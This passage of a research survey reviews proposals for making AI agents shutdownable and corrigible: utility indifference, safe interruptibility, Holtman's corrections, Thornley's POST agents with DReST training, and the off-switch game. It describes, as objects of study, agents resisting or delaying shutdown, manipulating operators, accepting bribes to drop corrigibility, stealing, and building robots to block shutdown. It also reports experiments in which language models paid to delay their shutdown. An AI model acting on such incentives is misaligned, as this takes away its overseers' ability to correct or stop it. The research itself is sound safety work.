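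### The agent's odd beliefs about the button

Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes a physical version of causal indifference that makes its drawbacks easier to see. A hidden three-sided die determines what happens to the button. With a tiny probability ε, an invisible mechanism holds the button up, and with the same probability it pushes the button down. Otherwise people control the button as usual. The agent sees the button but never the die. It gets *U_N* only when the mechanism holds the button up and *U_S* only when the mechanism pushes it down, so worlds in which people control the button contribute nothing to its expected utility. In the other worlds, force applied to the button has no effect, so the agent gains nothing by applying force or by stopping others from doing so.

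Taylor notes that such an agent would gather resources before the time when the button may be pressed and put off important decisions until afterwards, because it expects to learn which of two goals to pursue. This departs from the fifth desideratum, which requires the agent to pursue *U_N* as usual in every other respect, though the departure may be tolerable.

Her more serious objections concern the worlds that the agent ignores. In nearly all real cases, the button goes down because someone pushes it, but in the cases the agent cares about, the button's position is independent of what people do. The agent therefore acts as if the two were unrelated, and accepts bets that make sense only on that belief. Armstrong had found a version of this problem in the comments on Soares's 2014 post, which proposed a similar formula. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and someone offers the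 agent 2 units of task utility if the button variable reads "not pressed", in exchange for 1 unit now. Under the intervention do(no request), the agent expects −1 + 2 = 1, so it accepts, and in reality it loses 1. It would refuse the deal if the 2 units depended on whether people pushed the button, because the intervention doesn't change its beliefs about their behaviour. Soares conceded the point. He suggested having the agent act as if nobody else could observe the variable, but called this repair "horribly hacky".

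Taylor's other objection, which she credits to Yudkowsky, is that people who find that the button does not work may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, which would hurt the task. The agent gives full weight to worlds in which the mechanism holds the button up, and in some of those worlds people have tried to push it, failed and turned to bombs. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to prevent this, for example by manipulating people psychologically, even though it has no incentive to influence the button.

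By the path criterion, this happens because the intervention cuts the arrow from the agent's conduct to the button but leaves another path, which runs from the agent's conduct to what people want, then to the bombs, and then to the task. A path-specific objective could treat people's intentions and the button as one delicate state and draw both from the default course. People who want to stop the agent would then usually succeed in pressing the button, and failed attempts would be as rare as they really are. Some false beliefs would remain, because an agent that disregards its influence on the request must misjudge the odds of a request whenever that influence is real. If the agent's work is alarming enough to raise the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.9, an agent that plans with the default figure of 0.4 will accept an even bet that no press will come. It expects to gain 0.2 per unit staked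 but actually loses 0.8 on average.

Taylor attributes both of the problems she raises to neglecting nearly all the actual probability. She would prefer a form of indifference that doesn't use this kind of counterfactual, but was unsure whether one exists.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to influence the request may still influence it. The definition in *Agent Incentives* deliberately excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy pushed *X* in the same direction, there would be no instrumental control incentive on *X* if *X* did not affect the utility. In the cable example, a path-specific objective would not stop the agent from disabling the button, because the gain of 0.1 comes through the cable and not through the press.

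Carey and Everitt describe a case in which the side effect is on the human's judgement. An operator wants the agent to shut down half the time and, unless she is manipulated, asks for shutdown exactly when she wants it. Manipulating her raises the agent's task reward and may also keep her from asking. A causally indifferent agent manipulates her for the reward, then obeys whatever request she makes. With Carey and Everitt's numbers, she is worse off on average than if the agent had always shut down.

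Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third property to their account of delicate states. A state is *stable* if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, and they consider stability very hard to prove.

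Their experiment with a simulated recommender system shows what happens without stability. Users in the simulation grow more interested in whatever topics the system shows them, and the usual training speeds up this drift by favouring systems whose users become predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They did not stop it, because a system that predicts well shows users more of the topics they already like. Even a system that picked topics at random caused some drift.

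Whether a shutdown request is stable in this sense is an empirical question, and the answer will vary between agents. A person decides whether to press the button partly by looking at the agent's work, and almost anything the agent does may change what she sees. Calling some of these effects interference requires a baseline for comparison, and the diagram does not include one.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

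Two other designs have the same aim but don't use a diagram. One is an interruptible learning agent. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong wanted this agent to learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition, which has three parts. A function *I* equals 1 when someone is pressing the button and 0 otherwise. An interruption policy determines what the agent does while interrupted, and θ_t is the probability that an interruption takes effect at time *t*. The agent follows the interruption policy with probability *I* × θ_t and its own policy otherwise.

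The number θ_t starts below 1 so that interruptions cannot keep the agent from learning its task, and it rises towards 1 so that people can eventually rely on the button. The agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy it learns with these interruptions is still optimal in the limit when they are removed. The interruptions must therefore not permanently change what the agent tries to do.

Sarsa fails this test, while Q-learning passes it if it explores enough. Suppose a warehouse robot's best route leads through a corridor and is worth 10, but half the time a worker there takes over and sends the robot back for a reward of 0. A detour is worth 8 and is never interrupted. Sarsa values the corridor at about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it learns to take the detour. Policy-gradient methods, which are *on-policy* like Sarsa, have the same weakness. Q-learning, which is *off-policy*, values the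 corridor at 10 and keeps using it. Orseau and Armstrong show that even idealised agents that no computer could run can be made to pass in any computable environment without randomness.

How people interrupt the agent also matters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which a tile on the way to the goal has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent permanently. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the tile. Disabling the tile earns the highest reward, but a safely interruptible agent would not do it. Q-learning is safely interruptible when an interruption overrides the agent's action. If the interruption instead holds the agent in place, getting stuck on the tile is part of how the environment works, and an agent that learns this has a reason to disable the tile.

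Like a utility-indifferent agent, an off-policy learner plans as though no interruption will ever occur, so it doesn't guard against the harm an interruption could cause. A robot that values the corridor at 10 has no reason to avoid carrying a fragile load through it, even if a worker's interruption would make it drop the load. Safe interruptibility also applies only to the policy the agent eventually learns, so it doesn't limit what the agent does while learning.

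### Making the agent protect its own correction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) returns to agents that plan with full knowledge of their world and can change themselves. Its example is an agent in charge of a car factory. The agent gets a utility of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People will press a button after six time steps, and from then on the agent will lose 2 for each petrol car. It can spend a tenth of its production on lobbying to make the press come earlier or later. In Holtman's simulations, an agent without a correction lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so.

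Tuning the reward by hand works only at one point. When Holtman set the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2, the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. His solution is to have the agent calculate a payment itself at the moment of the press:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where *x* is the state of the world at that moment, V_N(x) is the reward that an agent with the original goal could still expect to earn from there, and V_S(x) is the same for the new goal. With this payment the agent built petrol cars for six steps, did no lobbying at any of the levels of power that Holtman tested, and switched to electric cars after the press. This is the sum that Bob's actuary would have to do, so the agent gains nothing by managing the news. Holtman's agent can do the sum because its model of the world is perfect.

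Holtman also attributes part of the 2015 paper's pessimism to its model, in which the agent's utility function sits outside the world and nothing can alter it. In his own model the reward function is part of the world, so the agent or anything else can rewrite it. The agent judges the future by its present reward function but predicts that its successor will act on whatever function it then has. The compensating reward is calculated on the assumption that the successor will faithfully pursue the intended post-press goal. If the agent rewrites its post-press rewards so that its successor will keep building petrol cars instead, it therefore expects less reward by its present function. In the simulations the agent refused any such change that might have altered its later behaviour, and was indifferent to changes that would not.

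The first correction is less effective for machines that are already running. A machine that ignores the button lowers V_S(x), and the correction rises by the same amount, as it did under utility indifference. Holtman adds a second correction to the reward function, and his proof that the agent meets all five desiderata applies to the version with both corrections. He also reports that a later paper of his describes an agent that provably meets all five but is still less corrigible than people would want.

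The proofs hold in a large set of worlds, but not in hostile ones. For example, no agent can stay corrigible if an unstoppable weasel chews through its wiring. An agent can also be bribed into giving up its corrigibility. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent new petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent turns down 4 cars but accepts 6, and then resumes lobbying. If Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent accepts only bribes of more than 5,000 cars. But too large a penalty would lead the agent to devote many resources to protecting itself from remote dangers such as giant meteorites, and would let anyone extort cars from it by threatening to tamper with its rewards.

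The proofs also require that pressing or disabling the button use some of the agent's resources. When either action reduced that step's car production by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. When production was unaffected, it was indifferent, and when production rose by 1 per cent, it pressed or disabled the button. Holtman proposes building the agent and the button so that tampering always takes substantial resources. For the cable, this would mean keeping the wiring well away from any convenient route.

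## Preferences that do not compare shorter and longer runs

The designs described so far put shutdown and continued work on a single scale, then either balance the two or stop the agent from counting its own influence on the shutdown request. Thornley instead proposes an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. In his view, such an agent is neutral about shutdown without anyone having to find the right value to assign to it.

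### A theorem that needs no utilities

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem turns the first three desiderata of Soares and colleagues into rules for the agent's behaviour. The agent must shut down when the button is pressed, and must not prevent or cause a press. The fifth desideratum, that the agent otherwise maximise *U_N*, is replaced with the looser requirement that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley's version has no requirement about subagents.

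His first theorem covers the choice between Leave, Prevent and Press when interfering is free. A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Let *N* be the lottery the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and *P* the lottery it expects after a press. Thorstad lists the theorem's six assumptions:

1. Whether the agent prefers one option to another does not depend on what else is available.
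2. Its preferences are transitive. If it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, then it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the lottery it likes better.
4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, moving probability from one to the other inside a larger lottery makes no difference to it.
5. It plans backwards, predicting what it would do at the next step and judging its present options by those predictions.
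6. It does not mind tampering with the button as such. It is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Press.

The theorem states that an agent that prefers *N* to *P* reliably chooses Prevent, and one that prefers *P* to *N* reliably chooses Press. The proof shows that the three options differ only in how likely a press is. By the fifth assumption, the agent sees each option as a mixture of what follows a press and what follows no press. By the sixth, each of these is equally good whichever option led to it, so the fourth lets us write all three options with the same *N* and *P*. In the running example, Prevent is 0.9*N* + 0.1*P*, Leave is 0.6*N* + 0.4*P*, and Press is 0.1*N* + 0.9*P*. By the third assumption, an agent that prefers *N* likes Prevent best, and by the first two, it reliably chooses Prevent when all three options are available.

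The proof never assigns a number to an outcome, so the result applies to more than expected-utility maximisers. The agent can avoid it only by having no preference between *N* and *P*. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) explains why theorems by Thornley and by Soares and colleagues make such a lack of preference look unlikely. The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are *complete*, which roughly means that if the agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. In the running example with *c* = 0, the agent has no preference between the short run and the long one only at *s* = 10.

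A patient agent gives more weight to later rewards. This helps it plan for the long term, which makes it more useful, but Thornley finds that more patient agents will also give up more reward to influence the shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and values each step at 0.9 times the one before. Staying on is then worth 10 units, and cutting the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1 is worth 3. If the agent instead values each step at 0.99 times the one before, staying on is worth 100 units and the same cut is worth 30.

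Thorstad objects that the theorem describes only the agent's *unconditional* preferences. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which people may ask the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so after one, an agent that wants to avoid disaster may prefer *P*, even if all six assumptions hold. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also violate the sixth assumption, because it would be disrespectful to block the button after a request.

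Thornley defends the sixth assumption by arguing that designers would struggle to train a reliable aversion to tampering, because whether an act counts as tampering depends on what people want. For example, an agent tampers if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Thorstad replies that an agent that often fails to do what people want may still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He is right that the theorem does not show such warnings would fail. But in his model the agent hears a request before it touches the button, and an agent that expects a request can act before anyone makes it or avoid hearing it.

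### A lack of preference that survives improvements

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it would always choose *X* when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that lacks a preference is *indifferent* if any improvement to either option would make it prefer that option, and it has a *preferential gap* if some improvement would leave it still choosing at random. An agent's preferences are *incomplete* if they contain a preferential gap.

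In his example, someone buying ice cream may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. This pattern is ordinary, but no utility function can describe it, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint and mint with chips, which must have different utilities.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online post, works in the other direction, inferring incomplete preferences from the desired behavior. The agent should never spend resources to influence whether the button is pressed, but it should spend them to get better outcomes in either case. In the running example, it must prefer a task worth 11 to one worth 10 while having no preference between shutdown and either task.

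Thornley's proposal is to train agents to have gaps of this kind. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends when it shuts down, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

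These gaps are larger than the one in the ice-cream shop, where raisins in the mint would make Thornley choose pistachio. No improvement or worsening, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between runs of different lengths. POST also puts almost no limits on the agent's preferences among runs of the same length. The agent might care only about making paperclips, the standard example of a badly aligned goal, and Thornley claims that it would still not resist shutdown.

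### Why the agent does not toss a coin over the button

Thornley argues that a competent agent in the outside world never chooses between definite lengths, so choosing at random between lengths would not lead it to block the button half the time. Every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and an agent that gave any length a probability of zero could never revise that probability, whatever evidence it saw. Blocking the button and leaving it alone are therefore *same-length lotteries*, meaning that they give a positive probability to all the same lengths. Together with three further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

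Getting from there to neutrality requires one more condition, that an agent with no preference between several lotteries will not pay to shift probability among them. For example, if a spinning wheel decides your ice-cream flavour and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you will not bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley expects training to produce this condition without any special effort. If a coffee-fetching agent bribed the barista to hand over the right-hand cup instead of an identical left-hand one, it would waste its user's money, and training would correct it.

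*Neutrality* means that, for any same-length lotteries *X* and *Y*, the agent always chooses *X* if it likes *X* at least as much as *Y* given each possible length and prefers *X* given at least one length. Thornley proves that the agent satisfies this condition by splitting each lottery into one part for each length. The agent lacks a preference between parts of different lengths, so it gains nothing by shifting probability between them. Choosing *Y* would mean accepting a worse part for such a shift, which the agent will not do.

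In the running example, all three options are worth *s* if shutdown comes early. If the task runs to the end, Leave is worth 10 and the others 9. Leave is at least as good in both cases and better in one, so the agent chooses it whatever the value of *s*. The agent still chooses Leave if a windfall raises the task's value to 20 or a breakdown cuts it to 6, as long as interfering would reduce that value.

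Thornley's example is a paperclip maker that knows people want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it has a 0.9 probability of making 1 paperclip in a short run and a 0.1 probability of making 3 in a longer one. Resisting swaps these probabilities but leaves it with one fewer paperclip in either case. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. The neutral agent compares only runs of the same length, and it allows shutdown because that gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the short run and 3 instead of 2 in the long run.

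The guarantee covers every situation in which each way of resisting is worse, in the sense that Neutrality requires, than some way of allowing shutdown. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resisting uses time, energy or computation that the agent could have used for its goals. In one of the two kinds of exception he discusses, the agent blocks shutdown by accident. For example, it may build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, as with the cable that ran through the button's wiring. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

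The other exception arises when resisting successfully would be evidence that the agent is powerful, so that it expects 10 paperclips if it resists and survives. Resisting is then worse given a short run and better given a long one, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would make only a token effort, which in his example raises its chance of a longer run from 0.1 to 0.1001. He adds that people can make resistance less appealing to the agent, for instance by training it to have even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting.

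Subagents remain a gap in the argument. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later experimental paper, acknowledges in its discussion that POST gives no guarantee about subagents, since the agent will create them if that looks good enough given each run length. Thornley replies that the easiest subagents to make are exact copies, which would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not spend resources to hide the others. This makes the others easier to catch but gives the agent no reason to make them obedient. A neutral agent will leave the stop function out of its machines if that saves time, unless its preferences among runs of the same length favour including it.

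A neutral agent that cares only about paperclips would also leave a broken shutdown button unrepaired. Thornley accepts this limit and aims only for agents that people can shut down, which is a weaker requirement than corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it.

### Whether traders could exploit the gaps

The usual argument against incomplete preferences is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have had for free. Someone with the ice-cream preferences above who holds mint with chips may swap it for pistachio, and then the pistachio for plain mint, because he has no preference between the two flavors in either swap. He then has something he likes less than what he started with. An agent that foresaw this might fill in the gaps in its preferences, and it would then have the complete preferences that cause the trouble.

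Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. It may give up mint with chips for pistachio, but only on a plan that rules out taking plain mint afterwards. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes a preference depend on what has already happened. Thornley does not try to refute them, because he is designing an agent and needs resolute choice to be possible and trainable, whether or not it is rational. If training also makes the agent stick to its plans, the agent has one less reason to change its preferences.

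A second argument concerns the *independence* axiom, which requires an agent that prefers *X* to *Y* to also prefer a half chance of *X* to a half chance of *Y* when the other half is the same in both. Neutral agents sometimes violate it, and there are money pumps for that too. Thornley takes this seriously because an agent might protect itself by adopting preferences that would lead it to resist shutdown. He replies that an agent will find it difficult and resource-intensive to rewrite its preferences, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that uses the fewest resources, which people are likely to notice. Predicting that people will notice is weaker than proving that the agent would keep its preferences.

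### Planning as if the odds were fixed

Neutrality alone leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent works to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first is better given a short run and the second given a long one. Thornley therefore adds conditions that lead to a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*. The agent chooses the lottery *X* with the highest value of

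Σ_l u_l(X_l),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths *l*, and u_l(X_l) is the expected utility of *X* given that the run has length *l*. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Training can set the scales of the functions u_l so that the agent acts as if short runs were rare, or as if they had any other fixed probability. It then behaves like a maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it will shut down.

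This approach resembles the path-specific and causal designs, except that the agent can hold accurate beliefs about its influence on its own shutdown, because its preferences give those beliefs no weight. Thornley counts this as an advantage. But accurate beliefs do not prevent bad choices. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that Thornley's agent treats a tiny chance of persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed. He concludes that the method can reduce performance and does not ensure corrigibility, and he proposes a different rule based on an option to refuse without penalty.

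Suppose people have ordered an agent to shut down, and the shutdown has a one in a thousand chance of failing. The agent can spend its last moments handing over its work or starting a new project. The handover is worth 1 however long the agent runs, while the project is worth nothing if the agent shuts down and 50 if it doesn't. On average the project is worth 0.05 and the handover 1, but with equal scales the agent gives the project a score of 50 and the handover a score of 2. Scales that make long runs count for very little would lead the agent to choose the handover, but they would also discourage long projects before any command, so the designer would need utilities that change once the agent receives the command.

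In Thornley's own example of reckless conduct, which has larger stakes, the money-making agent can work, earning $1 with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal, earning $2 with a 99 per cent chance. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100. On average, working earns the user about $100 and stealing about $3. But stealing earns $1 more whether the run is short or long, so the agent steals.

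Thorstad compares such an agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he is jailed, he will be better off not paying. The dodger's mistake is to ignore that paying keeps him out of jail. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by arguing that this reasoning fails for a person because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. The user still loses about $97.

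Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down after the theft and train it to dislike stealing, so designers have as many attempts as they need. He regards POST as a third line of defence, for cases where training has failed to align the agent fully or to make it averse to resisting shutdown. The argument works for thefts that people detect and can undo, but it is weaker if a single reckless act does lasting harm, since the agent gives no weight to the chance that the act will end its run.

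An agent that is reckless about shutdown need not be reckless about other dangers. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Under this definition, being hit by a car does not count as shutdown for a rubbish-collecting robot, so the robot can prefer to wait for a gap in the traffic. The definition also means that two runs have the same length if the signal arrives at the same moment, even if the agent stops in one and carries on in the other. POST alone therefore does not rule out refusing to stop. In his earlier proposal, Thornley handles this by assuming a button whose signal makes the agent shut down immediately.

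Neutrality+ also leads the agent to manage the news, because it judges each option by how things go given each run length. This kind of conditioning let the agent in the coin example profit from its mechanical arm. In Thornley's version, the agent earns $2 in its first two steps. Half the time, it then runs for one more step and earns nothing. The other half, it will probably shut down early, but it earns $3 in the extra step if it does not. Given the longer run, its average total is $2.50. If it first builds a robot that will block shutdown in the profitable case, that average rises to $3.33 and a shorter run is still worth $2, so the agent builds the robot.

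Thornley considers this unlikely to matter much in practice. An agent that waits until it sees the profitable case will not spend resources to resist, because resisting is then worse given either length. To resist, it must bind itself beforehand, which uses resources, but this deters it only if the amount is large enough. In his example, if the two lengths have equal scales, the agent would still build the robot at any cost up to about 42 cents at each length.

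### Training an agent to vary its lengths

A POST agent chooses at random between run lengths, but the usual way of training agents does not produce randomness, because some policy without randomness is always optimal for an agent that can always tell what situation it is in. In Thornley's method, the agent therefore faces the same task many times in a row, earns less for choosing a length it has chosen before, and cannot observe or remember its earlier choices. Since it cannot deliberately alternate, its best policy is to choose at random.

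The reward function is called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). In the *i*-th attempt at the same task, the agent receives

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here *c* is the agent's score on the task, *m* is the best score possible for the length it chose, *n* is the number of earlier attempts in which it chose that length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of longer runs, which allow higher scores. The power of λ penalises any length the agent has chosen in more than 1/*k* of its earlier attempts. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always chose the same length would receive about a fifth of *c*/*m* by its thirty-second attempt.

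Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced the method with two scores for a policy π. Neutrality measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices across lengths:

Neutrality(π) = −Σ_l Pr(L = l | π) · log₂ Pr(L = l | π).

With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness measures how well the agent does for the length it chose:

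Usefulness(π) = Σ_l Pr(L = l | π) · E_π(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l),

where *C* is the number of coins the agent collects and the maximum is the best that any policy could achieve at that length. The agents moved around a *gridworld*, a small board of squares with coins and a button that delays shutdown. They learned to be both neutral and useful by these measures, but they were very simple agents.

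Thorstad uses the gridworld to argue that the training can make an agent collect far fewer coins. Suppose a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time, no matter how many coins the longer run offers. If the short run yields 1 coin and the long run 10, the neutral agent averages 5.5 coins and an ordinary agent 10, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. The loss has no upper limit because the board's designer can always add coins to the longer run.

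The trainers acknowledge that expected coins would better match the everyday meaning of usefulness, but they reject it as a training target because an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer runs. Thornley would add that a deployed agent would not choose at random, because it does not face a choice between exactly two steps and exactly five. That removes the random choice from Thorstad's example, but the agent would still refuse to give up a single coin for more time. Nobody has yet measured how much this reduces the agent's usefulness in realistic work, and the researchers leave that to future experiments.

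In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural-network agents facing boards they had never seen. They trained the agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps. In the version of the paper updated on 7 October 2026, agents with an ordinary reward had a Neutrality of 0 on new boards, while DReST agents had 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75.

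The DReST agents were also more useful on new boards, scoring 0.74 with either algorithm against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents did better on the training boards. The researchers had not expected this and suggest that random choice keeps agents from fitting their training boards too closely.

### Paying for more time

The gridworld results show that training can instil POST, at least in part. They do not show whether an agent with POST will refuse to accept worse performance to make a later shutdown more likely, which Cullen and colleagues tested on four language models. Each training prompt described a task and asked the model to choose when to shut down and how well to do the work. The test then put the models in a situation they had not trained on. In one test prompt, a model summarising a legal case has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, and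 it can spend time on a script that cuts this chance to 25 per cent. The script raises the summary's average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline to write it because it lowers the score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late.

| Model | Neutrality after DReST | Paid to delay shutdown: ordinary reward | Paid to delay shutdown: DReST | Paid when the gain was small: ordinary reward | Paid when the gain was small: DReST |
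|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

With the ordinary reward, every model's average Neutrality was 0.06 or lower. DReST raised Neutrality a great deal and made every model less willing to give something up for a later shutdown. But all four still did so in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test, whereas a neutral agent never would. The models almost never gave anything up for an earlier shutdown, with or without DReST, so they still clearly preferred to run longer.

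The proof that POST leads to Neutrality assumes that an agent satisfies POST perfectly and meets several other conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy by default. These models satisfy POST only partly and may not satisfy all the other conditions. The gpt-oss model came closest to choosing lengths evenly, but it paid more often than Qwen or Granite.

Cullen and colleagues also considered whether DReST merely makes models more random, which would pull every rate towards 50 per cent. But Qwen's and Granite's rates fell below 50 per cent when the gain was small. The models also still influenced shutdown in 95 to 100 per cent of answers when doing so improved their score for a given length, as a neutral agent should. Making Qwen's answers more random by other means hardly changed how often it paid, but no setting they tried made it as random as DReST did, so they could not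 compare the DReST model with an equally random one.

The October 2026 update corrected earlier results with language models, after the researchers found that the order of the options in the prompts explained part of those results. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. DReST-trained models kept almost all of the randomness in their choice of length when the order of the options stayed fixed.

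## Agents that defer to the human's decision or want to be shut down

A neutral agent will not spend resources to disable its shutdown button or to repair it. Some researchers prefer an agent that cares what happens to the button. One proposal is an agent that values the human's decision because the human may know something it does not. Another is an agent that wants to be shut down and does useful work only because it cannot yet reach the button.

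### Why an uncertain robot waits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a game between a human and a robot, in which the robot moves first. The robot has one plan, which would give the human some utility *U*. The human knows *U* and the robot does not, but the robot's goal is to maximize her utility.

| Robot's move | What follows | Utility |
|---|---|---|
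| Act | It bypasses the off switch and carries out the plan | *U* |
| Switch off | It shuts itself down | 0 |
| Defer | It shows her the plan and waits for her decision | *U* if she allows the plan, 0 if she switches the robot off |

These moves correspond roughly to Prevent, Press and Leave in the running example. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who judges perfectly allows the plan only if it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

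Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the robot's gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off instead of deferring, and the second is what it would lose by acting. Here they are 6 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has no reason to bypass the switch or to switch itself off. This is a version of a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who can act on it.

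The result depends on the robot treating a press of the switch as evidence about the plan's value. If lightning tripped the switch 40 per cent of the time, regardless of how good the plan was, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while acting would be worth 2. A robot that treats the human as a random event has the same reason to disable the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with chance *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth

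0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot gives the plan a chance *p* of being good, with *p* above one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring 10*p* − 10*e*, so the robot defers only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In other words, it compares the human's chance of being wrong with its own. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar two-valued version of the game to map the conditions under which the agent stays corrigible.

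Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with no doubt about its plan defers only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model of human error. If the robot is certain, deferring to a fallible human is a mixture of acting and switching off, and one of those is better than the mixture. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan defers only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

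Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right to bypass the human's decision. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the car relies on its own estimates of the child's judgement and of its own driving. The same calculation will lead a robot to bypass a competent adult if it underrates her judgement or overrates its own plan.

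Their fuller model has a human who errs more often when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from deferring is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C),

where π′ is how sharply the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows, and less attractive as she overrules confident guesses more often.

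Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer, but too much uncertainty can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of the signal. Any further uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was sharper when the robot had more plans to choose from.

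*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a human in each of many rounds. The robot infers what she cares about from her orders so far, then decides whether to follow the latest one. The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human always gives the best order. With any other human, it sometimes disobeys, to her benefit. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. A more error-prone human eventually gains more from the robot's disobedience, although the robot takes longer to learn from her.

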